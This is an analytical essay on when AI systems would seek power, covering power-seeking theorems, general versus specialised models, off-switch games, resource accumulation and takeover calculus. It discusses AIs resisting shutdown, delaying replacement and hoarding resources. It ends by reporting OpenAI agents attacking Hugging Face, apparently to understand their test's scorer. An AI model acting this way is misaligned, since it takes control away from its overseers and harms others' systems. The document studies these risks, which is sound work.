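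He accepts that real choices are rarely this simple, because nearly every action rules something out. Two positions may be impossible to rank when each allows something the other does not. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the "veto" position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the "boost" position, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/6 each. The table shows how well three kinds of agent can expect to do.

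| Kind of agent | Veto position | Boost position |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (one outcome worth 0, three worth 1) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Average over agents whose values are random numbers between 0 and 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the power to prevent the one outcome it considers bad, while an agent that is hard to please wants the power to promote the one outcome it considers good. An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent it is cannot predict its choice. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power can reliably predict such choices without further information about the agent's goals. POWER assigns a number to every state, but only after the observer has assumed how likely each goal is. Under the assumption in the last row, the two positions would have equal POWER.

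The exception is absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No agent can do better, whatever its goal. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, so an observer can predict more about an AI that has a good chance of attaining it. Where many parties hold power and none can dominate, seeking power usually carries large risks and drawbacks, so an observer can predict much less from knowing that power is useful.

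The better an agent expects to do without absolute power, the more likely success must be for an attempt to seize it to be worthwhile. Suppose an agent in the boost position can make such an attempt, with success worth 1 and failure worth 0. The hard-to-please agent, which expects 0.50 if it does nothing, should try if its chance of success is above one half. The easy-to-please agent should try only if its chance is above five in six. In the veto position, the easy-to-please agent could already guarantee an outcome it likes, so it would have no reason to try.

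The same is true of any agent that can be certain of getting its favourite outcome by a narrower route. Absolute power is useful to an agent with a fixed goal because it includes the one ability the agent needs, and the agent may never use the other abilities.

### Do the theorems apply to the AI systems people build?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that these theorems support fears of an AI catastrophe. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, he separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that many agents would pursue power, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The fear of catastrophe depends on the last claim. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

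Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. They acknowledge that these results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power, and that they do not yet understand when POWER-seeking would disempower others. Their suggestion that patient agents would gather resources at others' expense is a conjecture.

Tarsney gives an example in which one person's power doesn't limit anyone else's. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and each will accept whatever toppings anyone else suggests, so each has absolute power over the order. But he thinks that when agents want different things and will not defer, one agent's power must at least partly limit another's.

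Thorstad also objects that the theorems use simple forms of reinforcement learning, which cannot capture even human thought, to model an AI supposedly clever enough to overpower humanity. A defender can answer that the model describes which actions are best for a given goal, not how the agent thinks. A sophisticated planner and a simple robot that both wanted the garage would choose the same door.

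A similar answer partly meets his complaint that the agents in these theorems lack morality. An AI that cares about people also has a reward function, which gives a very low value to outcomes in which people lose control. The theorems include such goals, so the disagreement is about how common they will be. This answer does not cover an AI that refuses certain actions whatever their results. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we should think it as likely to be drawn to seeking power for its own sake as to be averse to it. But we usually know something, because developers choose what to train an AI to do.

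Thorstad's most damaging objection also rests on this. The theorems give equal weight to every rearrangement of a goal's rewards, while developers try to choose a good one. Thorstad points out that some of the dangers in these models have simple remedies. In a model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, for example, an agent strips resources from any region of the universe it doesn't care about, and its designers could prevent this by making it care a great deal about the region where people live. A defender can reply that this remedy assumes developers can reliably give an AI the goal they intend. Turner and colleagues expect that to be difficult, but their theorem doesn't prove this, and Thorstad is right that it needs a separate argument.

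The theorem can still help estimate what happens when training fails. Suppose a developer trains the robot to prefer the kitchen, which stands for accepting shutdown. The training works 95% of the time and otherwise leaves the robot with a random goal. The chance that the robot takes the right-hand door is then three-quarters of 5%, or 3.75%. Adding a thousand rooms beyond the landing would raise that chance to almost 5%, but no number of extra rooms could raise it above 5%.

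The 5% figure has to come from evidence about training. One commenter on Gallow's draft argued that the only non-arbitrary way to assign probabilities to goals is to ask how often actual training procedures produce them. Gallow likewise calls for empirical work on the desires that future systems are likely to have. Even a 5% chance that a very capable AI resists being switched off could be far too high.

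## Do general or specialised AI systems do the work more efficiently?

A developer who fears an AI might resist shutdown could try to give it a better goal or build a system that is good at only one kind of work. Whether customers would choose the narrower system depends on how well it performs and what it costs.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler expected advanced AI to take the form of many specialised services. One might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others would develop new services. Together they could do almost anything, although no single system would need broad aims. Others expect general systems to prevail, because a skill learned on one task often helps with another, and a developer can spread the cost of a general model over all its uses.

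In *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith discusses specialisation as a way to limit what an AI can do. An AI skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy, might be just as useful for curing cancer and much less dangerous. A specialised system may also do its one job better, just as the best separate camera and torch are better than an iPhone's.

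Yet people carry the phone, because one device that does everything is more convenient. Carlsmith adds that a factory with specialised robots may have to replace them whenever it changes its product, and that separate assistants for email, travel and scheduling are harder to coordinate than one. Specialisation is also an imperfect protection, since a well-coordinated set of narrow systems could act like one general agent, and an AI that was good only at hacking could still copy itself onto many computers.

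### A general model against one tuned for a contest

OpenAI could compare the two approaches when it entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. It started with o1, a general model that reasons step by step before it answers, then trained it further on programming problems and added a procedure its engineers designed for the contest. The resulting system, o1-ioi, wrote thousands of candidate programs, tried them on invented test cases, and submitted the most promising 50 for each problem.

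OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares this system with o3, a newer general model with no contest-specific procedure. The table shows their ratings on Codeforces, a programming contest website, and their IOI scores out of 600. The gold medal cutoff was about 360.

| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | – |
| o1 with extra coding training | 1807 | 156 (random choice of submissions) |
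| o1-ioi, with the full procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 396 |

Tuning greatly improved o1's results on Codeforces, and three-quarters of the gain came from a procedure that engineers had designed by hand rather than from the extra training. But o3 improved on the tuned o1 by almost as much without that procedure. It often wrote a slow, simple program to check the answers of its faster one, so it had learned part of the procedure itself.

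The comparison was uneven because OpenAI used much more computing power to train o3 than o1, and ran o3 on the IOI problems after the contest had ended. It also didn't test a version of o3 tuned in the same way, which might have done better still. Even so, the result shows that tuning can lose its value quickly when general models are improving, much as specialised chips did when general processors improved every year.

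### Small models that learn from large ones

Tuning looks more attractive when the aim is to save money. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) tuned two of NVIDIA's models for programming contests. The smaller, Nano, uses 3 billion weights to produce each token and the larger, Ultra, uses 55 billion, so Nano needs roughly an eighteenth as much arithmetic per token. The table shows how well each model did with a single attempt on two contests and a collection of contest problems, along with results for GLM-5.2, a general model that they did not tune.

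| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 (a university contest) | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 21.7% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| Nano, tuned | 48.5% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| Ultra | 45.5% | 54.0% | 72.6% |
| Ultra, tuned | 50.7% | 57.4% | 74.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.0% | 65.7% | 83.8% |

Tuning more than doubled Nano's scores, which brought it past the untuned Ultra on the IOI and close to it on the other two tests. Tuning added only a few points to Ultra, which was already strong. GLM-5.2 beat all of them without tuning.

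Most of Nano's improvement came from training on 1.2 million worked solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model. Training on the output of a stronger model helped more. Ultra scored 59.4% on the IOI when trained with GLM-5.2 and 50.7% when trained with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though both scores were below GLM-5.2's own. Drexler could therefore be right that customers will mostly use narrow systems, but developers would still need general models to train them.

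A small tuned model is worth making only if there is enough work for it. Suppose tuning costs $500,000 and cuts the cost of an answer from 18 cents with a general model to 1 cent. The tuned model pays for itself after about 2.9 million answers, or 8,000 a day for a year. If a new general model halves the price of an answer to 9 cents, recovering the cost of tuning within a year takes about 17,000 answers a day. A company that handles the same kind of request all day could reasonably tune a model, but one with a few varied requests would do better to rent a general one.

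Extra computation can also replace tuning. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) with gpt-oss-120b, a general model whose weights anyone can download. They generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, and submitted a selection. In tests by Ficek and colleagues, a single attempt by the same model scored about 244 points out of 600, while gold required 438.

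For IOI 2026, Ficek and colleagues combined both methods and scored 535 points, more than the best human contestant's 498. The run was unofficial and unsupervised, and used up to 760 GPUs. They had added several steps for that contest. Their ordinary procedure later averaged 522 points over five runs, with a best of 546, so the extra steps may have contributed little.

NVIDIA employed both teams and gains if customers adopt such methods, because it sells the GPUs that the methods need. Ficek and colleagues also tested their models only on contest programming, so the results don't show whether tuning made the models worse at other work. Biologists can check for this kind of loss in yeasts by growing them on many foods.

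### Do teams of AI agents beat a single agent?

Drexler's services would have to work together, and developers already build teams of AI agents with separate roles. In recent experiments, the agents in a team have usually been copies of one general model with different instructions or tools, so they test whether dividing the work helps, not whether using narrow models helps.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked separately and pooled their results. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, debated with each other, or did both. Every arrangement had the same tools and instructions and a similar step limit. The table shows average success rates on five of the six kinds of task.

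| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office work | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis is naturally divided among several agents. One can read regulatory news while another studies company filings and a third looks at the company's operations, and a coordinator can combine their findings. Crafting in Minecraft doesn't divide as naturally. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

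Averaged over all the tasks, the teams did about as well as a single agent, but Kim and colleagues estimate that the teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens to perform equally well. Becker and Murphy described the same trade-off for human specialists.

Kim and colleagues varied how the agents communicated, not how specialised they were. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, included a team with specialist roles. Two agents tried to answer the question, one collected the relevant facts, and one looked for pitfalls. The questions required combining several facts, and the whole team had the same budget of thinking tokens as a single agent.

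With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent answered 39.0% of questions correctly on average and the team with roles 36.5%. Four other kinds of team also scored lower than the single agent. With only 100 tokens, most teams did better than the single agent, but Tran and Kiela note that this was too few for either to do any useful reasoning. At every larger budget, a single agent was either the best or too close to the best to tell apart.

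Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. When one agent summarises a document for another, the summary can't contain more information about the answer than the document does, and may contain less. A single agent that reads the whole document therefore has at least as good a chance of answering correctly as one that reads only the summary, provided it uses everything it reads. Language models often overlook details in long or cluttered texts, so a team that filters the text first can sometimes do as well as a single agent.

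Many earlier reports of successful teams of AI agents did not account for the extra computation the teams used. A fairer comparison gives a single model several attempts and takes its most common answer. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that teams designed automatically by software consistently did worse than a single model used this way and cost up to ten times as much. Teams designed by experts beat the automatic ones on one of the paper's datasets, so part of the problem was poor design.

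*PACE* (2026) pools 516 team configurations from nine studies, including those by Tran and Kiela and by Jwalapuram and colleagues. On average, the teams scored 2.6 percentage points below the single-model method each study used for comparison. More than a third of the configurations came from one study with especially poor results for teams, so the average depends heavily on that study.

### A team that serves customers

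Kim and colleagues also proposed a rule for when to use a team of agents. In their data, adding agents stopped helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks, because fewer mistakes were left to correct and the overhead of coordinating remained. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested this rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company.

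Yang and Shi compared a single agent with a team in which a coordinator talked to the customer, a database agent looked up and changed records, and an adviser interpreted company policy. Another model played the customer. They published their plan before they started, then ran about 7,950 conversations with six models. Of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed their basic technical checks, the team did worse than the single agent in 12 and about equally well in the other. The team typically wrote 2.8 to 6.1 times as many tokens.

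In two of those combinations, the single agent succeeded only about a third of the time, so Kim and colleagues' rule predicted that a team would help, but the team did worse by 13 and 22 percentage points. Yang and Shi then removed the team's token limit in the three combinations where the single agent was weakest. At best, the team matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

But the coordinator in their team did not have the descriptions of the database agent's tools, so it often gave orders that the database agent could not follow. Only about a quarter of its orders to change a record went through exactly as written. Giving it the descriptions raised this to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the whole experiment with this change. Their results are therefore strong evidence against this particular team, but weaker evidence against a team whose members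 know what the others can do.

### Broad models, broad goals and broad power

People discussing general AI often confuse three kinds of breadth. A model is broad if it can do many kinds of work. A goal is broad if it depends on much of the world or on the distant future. An agent has broad power if it can bring about many different outcomes. Carlsmith similarly treats an AI's objectives, capabilities and circumstances as three separate things people could try to control.

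The experiments on tuning and teams are mostly about broad models. They suggest that broad models are a good default when work is varied or general models are improving quickly, and that narrow ones save money on large amounts of similar work. The experiments provide little evidence about goals, because the researchers gave every system a narrow task.

A general model can have a narrow goal, such as answering one customer's question before the conversation ends. Carlsmith thinks that an AI with such a short-term goal would have less reason to gather power, because it would have little time to benefit from it. He doubts that developers will build only AIs with short-term goals, since people will also want AIs to run companies and manage long experiments.

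A narrow system can also have a broad goal. An AI that was good only at trading shares, but whose goal was to make its owner as rich as possible over fifty years, would have reason to gather money without limit. Even a narrow goal can make broad power useful, as with Omohundro's chess robot.

An AI's power depends partly on what people allow it to do. At IOI 2024, o1-ioi scored 213 points under the limit of 50 submissions per problem. When OpenAI later raised only that limit, to 10,000, the same model scored 362 on the same problems, enough for a gold medal.

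In Yang and Shi's team, every agent was a copy of the same broad model, but only the database agent could change the company's records. This restriction did not measurably reduce the number of wrongful changes. But it was a weak test of dividing power, because the database agent could not veto the coordinator's orders. Yang and Shi designed a version in which the policy adviser could veto them, but did not test it.

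Carlsmith warns that limits on power are harder to enforce against a more capable AI. He compares this to denying a contractor access to the company's bank account, which works with most contractors but might fail with one who is good at hacking. A developer who chooses a broad model because it is cheaper or more useful may therefore have to spend more on limiting its power.

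## Which conditions would lead an AI to commit rather than hedge?

Whether an AI commits its resources to its task or keeps them in reserve depends on how sure it is of its goal, how far ahead it looks and whether it has rivals. That choice partly determines how much a developer has to spend on limiting the AI's power.

### When the AI does not know what people want

The hallway robot had a definite goal room, so it gained nothing by keeping the other doors unlocked. An AI that tries to do what a person wants may be less certain of its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies a robot whose only goal is to do what is best for a person, but which does not know exactly what that is. The robot can carry out a plan at once, bypassing its off switch, or switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

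Suppose a robot's plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to a person and a 40% chance of being worth −10, and the person knows which but the robot doesn't. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Proposing the plan and leaving the off switch alone is worth 6, because the person allows a good plan and stops a bad one. The difference of 4 is an option value, which the robot gains by waiting for the person's decision.

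The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. The last column of the table shows the case where the person sometimes makes the wrong choice.

| How sure the robot is that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of proposing the plan | Gain from proposing | Proposing pays if the person errs less often than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
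| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | Never |

A robot should defer only to someone who is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue, for example, that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. They assume that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, but still find that deferring becomes less attractive as the robot grows more certain or the person less reliable. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes that if people make mistakes, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

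*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a person and an AI that each know things the other does not. In this setting, an AI that wants to help sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even if the person always reasons perfectly.

Uncertainty about a goal makes an AI cautious only if it can learn more. A robot that is 60% sure of its plan and has nobody to ask should carry out the plan just as if it were certain. Bernanke made the same point about firms whose uncertainty will not shrink soon. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with a source of information other than people might disable its off switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

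Developers cannot solve this by making an AI doubt everything, because it would then be too unsure of what people want to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the AI can choose from.

An AI that expects to learn its goal later also has reason to protect other people's options. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a game in which an AI starts work before a person tells it the goal, so it aims to do well on average across the plausible goals. Suppose the hallway robot has to leave today but will learn only tomorrow what each room is worth. It should go to the landing, where it can expect 3/4, rather than the kitchen, where it can expect 1/2. The extra 1/4 is now a real gain, though a robot with a known goal could not collect it.

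Turner also tested a method that rewards an AI for its task and penalises it for changing its ability to do other tasks. In simple simulated worlds this made the AI careful about irreversible side effects, even when he chose the other tasks at random. He does not claim that the method reliably stops an AI from seeking power.

### When the AI is certain of the wrong thing

A robot that is unsure whether its plan is worth 5 or 10 gains nothing by deferring, because the plan is worth carrying out either way. Deferring can help only if the robot thinks the plan might do harm.

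*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can make an AI commit to a risky action whatever a person tells it. The AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In one case in ten, a sign error in the AI's reward function makes it believe that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both figures are more than 1, so the faulty AI always takes the risky action. The person therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases. Averaged over all cases, that is a loss of 2.5, which is more than the AI can gain in the other 95%. A shutdown button does not help, because the faulty AI has no reason to shut down when the person presses it.

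These figures make the error as harmful as possible. If the bad outcome were −20 instead of −50, people would still gain on average, but the AI would ignore the shutdown order in either case.

Carey then tried some repairs:

- If the developer hard-codes the AI to obey shutdown orders, the person can ask for the safe action and shut the AI down if it does anything else. This brings in 0.9 on average, but it fails if the AI can find a route on which the button does not work.
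- If the AI gets a large reward for shutting down, an AI without the error will shut down too, and nobody gains anything.
- If the reward only matches what the AI would have expected had it carried on, the AI no longer minds being shut down. Even a trivial gain from getting round the button, such as reusing its parts, is then enough to make the AI do so.

Carey concludes that a shutdown system should work even when the rest of the AI contains mistakes, for example because it depends only on a small module that engineers have checked. The off-switch game still gives a good reason to build AIs that are uncertain about their goals, but this uncertainty helps only if it allows for the mistakes their developers make.

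### How far ahead the AI looks

An AI that is sure of its goal may still build up resources before it uses them. Suppose an AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible by a fixed date. Its factory can either make one tonne of paperclips a year or make more machinery, which enlarges the factory at a continuous rate of 50% a year.

Suppose an AI is trying to make as many paperclips as it can before a deadline, and work that would make one tonne of paperclips can instead add half a tonne to its factory's yearly capacity. With three years left, the extra capacity will make 1.5 tonnes, so the AI should expand the factory. With one year left, it will make only half a tonne, so the AI should make paperclips. In general, if resources grow at rate *a* and output is proportional to resources, the AI should put everything into growth until 1/*a* before the deadline, then everything into output.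 In this example, it should switch two years before the deadline.

| Years until the deadline | Years spent on growth | Paperclips made | Paperclips made without growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 0 | 1 tonne a year | 1 tonne a year |
| 3 | 1 | 3.3 tonnes | 3 tonnes |
| 5 | 3 | 9 tonnes | 5 tonnes |
| 10 | 8 | 109 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| 20 | 18 | 16,200 tonnes | 20 tonnes |

The AI never accumulates anything if its deadline is short, but spends nearly all its time accumulating if it is long. The 20-year factory, for example, makes no paperclips in its first decade.

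The AI switches two years early because machines take time to make paperclips. If it could sell the factory at full value and buy paperclips with the money, it should keep growing until almost the last moment. An AI therefore has reason to hoard for longer when its resources are easy to convert.

Animals face a similar choice between growing and breeding. *Why wait?* (2026) considers animals for which a larger body brings in more energy, but with diminishing returns. If offspring are proportional to the energy spent on them, the animal should switch completely from growing to breeding when an extra unit of body weight would add less energy a year than the discount rate, which combines the risk of dying with the population's growth rate. In one standard model, energy intake rises with the three-quarter power of weight and upkeep in proportion to weight. If upkeep takes 10% of body weight a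 year, doubling the discount rate from 5% to 10% cuts the best adult size by about two-thirds. If extra energy instead brings fewer and fewer offspring, the animal should grow and breed at the same time.

For an AI, the chance that its developer will replace it works like the risk of dying. A commenter on *Toy problem*, a forum post about whether to increase production or use it, suggests handling an uncertain end date by discounting later results. An AI that expects its developer to replace it soon therefore has less reason to accumulate. But it may have reason to delay its replacement if it can, since extending the deadline from three years to five nearly triples output in the paperclip example.

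### The turnpike theorem

The paperclip factory spends the middle of its life growing, whatever its owner wants at the end. The economist Paul Samuelson and his co-authors compared this to taking a motorway. A driver going to a nearby village uses minor roads, but a driver going a long way takes the motorway, even if that adds a few miles at either end.

Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, give a precise version. In the class of problems they start with, an agent steers a system from a starting point to a destination over a time *T* and pays a cost at every moment. There is one steady state with the lowest running cost, and the agent's distance from it at time *t* is at most a constant multiplied by

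e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t))

where ν measures how quickly the agent can approach the steady state. The first term shrinks as the agent leaves its starting point, and the second grows as it nears its destination. If ν is 1 per year, the limit at the midpoint of a 20-year journey is about 3,000 times tighter than at the midpoint of a four-year one.

The steady state does not depend on where the agent starts or finishes, so agents with different destinations behave almost identically for most of a long journey. This resembles instrumental convergence, and Turner and colleagues mention turnpike theory as earlier work on how certain ways of accumulating tend to be best. However, the steady state depends on what the agent is optimising for along the way. Two AIs that want different things in 2060 may share a steady state, but an AI that wants something every day until then will have its own.

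The turnpike also need not consist of general-purpose resources. Samuelson and his co-authors noted that the best assets to hold along it are those that grow fastest, even if the agent does not want them at the end. If specialised chip factories grew fastest, a patient AI would put its wealth into them and accept the cost of converting it later. A long horizon therefore gives an AI reason to accumulate, and it may do so by committing heavily to specialised assets.

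### Discounting and POWER

Patience also affects which door the hallway robot chooses. Suppose the landing has its own random reward and the robot has to spend one step there. With a discount factor of γ, the right door, which leads to three rooms, is best for 1/2 + γ/4 of goals. If the robot has to walk through ten such landings to reach the rooms, the share is 1/2 + γ^10/4.

| Discount factor | Right door is best, one landing | Right door is best, ten landings |
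|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 59% |
| 0.99 | 75% | 73% |

A robot that looks only one step ahead gives no weight to options beyond that step. One with a discount factor of 0.9 gives much more weight to nearby options than to options ten steps away. An AI's patience therefore has to be judged against how long it takes to get and use power. In his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith gives the example of an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Hacking into extra computers might help, but it would take too long.

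Carlsmith sees no strong commercial argument for AIs that look infinitely far ahead, but an AI might come to do so by accident, for instance if it learned to avoid harm and took this to include harm in the distant future.

Turner and colleagues' shutdown result applies to agents that do not discount future rewards. They also show that POWER, their measure of how well an agent can do across many goals, changes only gradually as the discount factor approaches 1. A step that leads to more POWER for an infinitely patient agent therefore also leads to more POWER for a very patient one. They left open whether that step would be the very patient agent's best choice for most goals.

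They also prove that when an agent can move back and forth between two positions in one step, the difference in POWER between them is at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A patient agent therefore loses almost no POWER by taking a step it can reverse, so it needs to be careful only about irreversible steps.

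### What rivals change

An AI with rivals loses more by waiting, as does a firm that fears pre-emption. *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a 1998 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, models an extreme case of this in the colonisation of space. The colonists who move on fastest reach the frontier, and those who stop to save or enjoy their resources fall behind. Competition therefore favours colonists who use what they find to travel further, even if nobody prefers that outcome.

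Rivals can also make reserves more valuable. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources and a project that returns 1.5 for each unit invested. A rival may attack and take everything, but a reserve of 30 is enough to deter it. If the AI invests everything, it ends up with 150 or nothing. If it invests 70 and keeps 30 in reserve, it ends up with 135 for certain, which is better on average if the chance of an attack is above 10%. If the AI knew what kind of attack to expect, it could probably buy a specialised defence for less than 30. Because it doesn't know, it needs money, energy and computing power that it can use against any kind of attack. A rival cannot easily tell such a reserve from preparations for an attack, and may build up its own.

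Competition can therefore lead an AI to commit quickly to most of its projects and still hold more in reserve than it would without competitors.

In 2019, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed the "strategy-stealing assumption", which says that people could copy any strategy an AI with different values might use to gain long-run influence, and do about as well with similar resources. If people start with most of the world's resources, they should keep most of the influence. Christiano means flexible influence, which people can use for whatever they later decide they want, so they would not have to settle their final goals before competing.

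The assumption can easily fail over long periods. Suppose people start with 70% of all resources and AIs with 30%. If both holdings grow at 5% a year, the shares never change. If the AIs' holdings grow at 6% instead, the AIs will own more than half after a century. People could fall behind this way just by spending more of their income on living well while AIs with long horizons reinvest theirs. To reinvest as much as the AIs, people would have to put off using their resources for the things they want.

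An AI may also get ahead by breaking the rules. Carlsmith argues that an AI will seek power in ways people did not intend only if its best plan for doing so beats its best alternative. That depends on:

- how good the alternative is
- how much the AI values the power it would gain
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it
- how likely it is to succeed
- how bad failure would be

His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million, with even odds of getting away with it. She would then have to live in hiding.

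Suppose she values her present life at 60, getting the money and living in hiding at 100, and failure at 0, and that having to lie and steal lowers the value of success by 15, to 85. With a 50% chance of success, the theft is worth 42.5 to her on average, so she keeps her job. She would steal only if her chance of success were above 71%, or above 86% if failure meant prison and she valued that at −100.

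Now suppose she expects a rival to take her job, so her present life is worth only 30. Even with the threat of prison, the chance of success she needs falls to 70%. But if rivals would also take part of the money, so success was worth 60 instead of 100, it rises to 90%. Competition can make a gamble for power more or less attractive, depending on whether it lowers the value of the alternative or the prize more.

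Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI takeover rely on an AI so powerful that it could succeed easily and by many routes. Such an AI need not worry about failure and can choose a route it does not object to, so even a slight preference for more power would be enough to make it attempt takeover. An AI with capable rivals is seldom in that position. People can then influence its choice by making the alternatives to takeover better or success less likely, as well as by trying to give it better goals.

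### How current AI agents behave

Carlsmith thinks that existing AI agents already meet many of the other conditions for seeking power, such as making plans and acting on them. That does not mean they are good at judging when to keep their options open. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025), Pan, Xie and Wilson had models play a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones, and some elements lead to many more combinations than others. Most models did worse than people, although OpenAI's o1 did better. People considered how many new combinations an element might open up, while the weaker models mainly chose what they had tried least. Developers have since replaced these models several times. The game also had no rivals or deadline to reward committing early.

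Agents in more realistic settings have sometimes sought things their developers did not intend them to have. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their test's scorer worked. We can infer little about an agent's goal from such an attack, because an agent that wants a good score and one that wants lasting power could both begin by breaking into a system that holds useful information.
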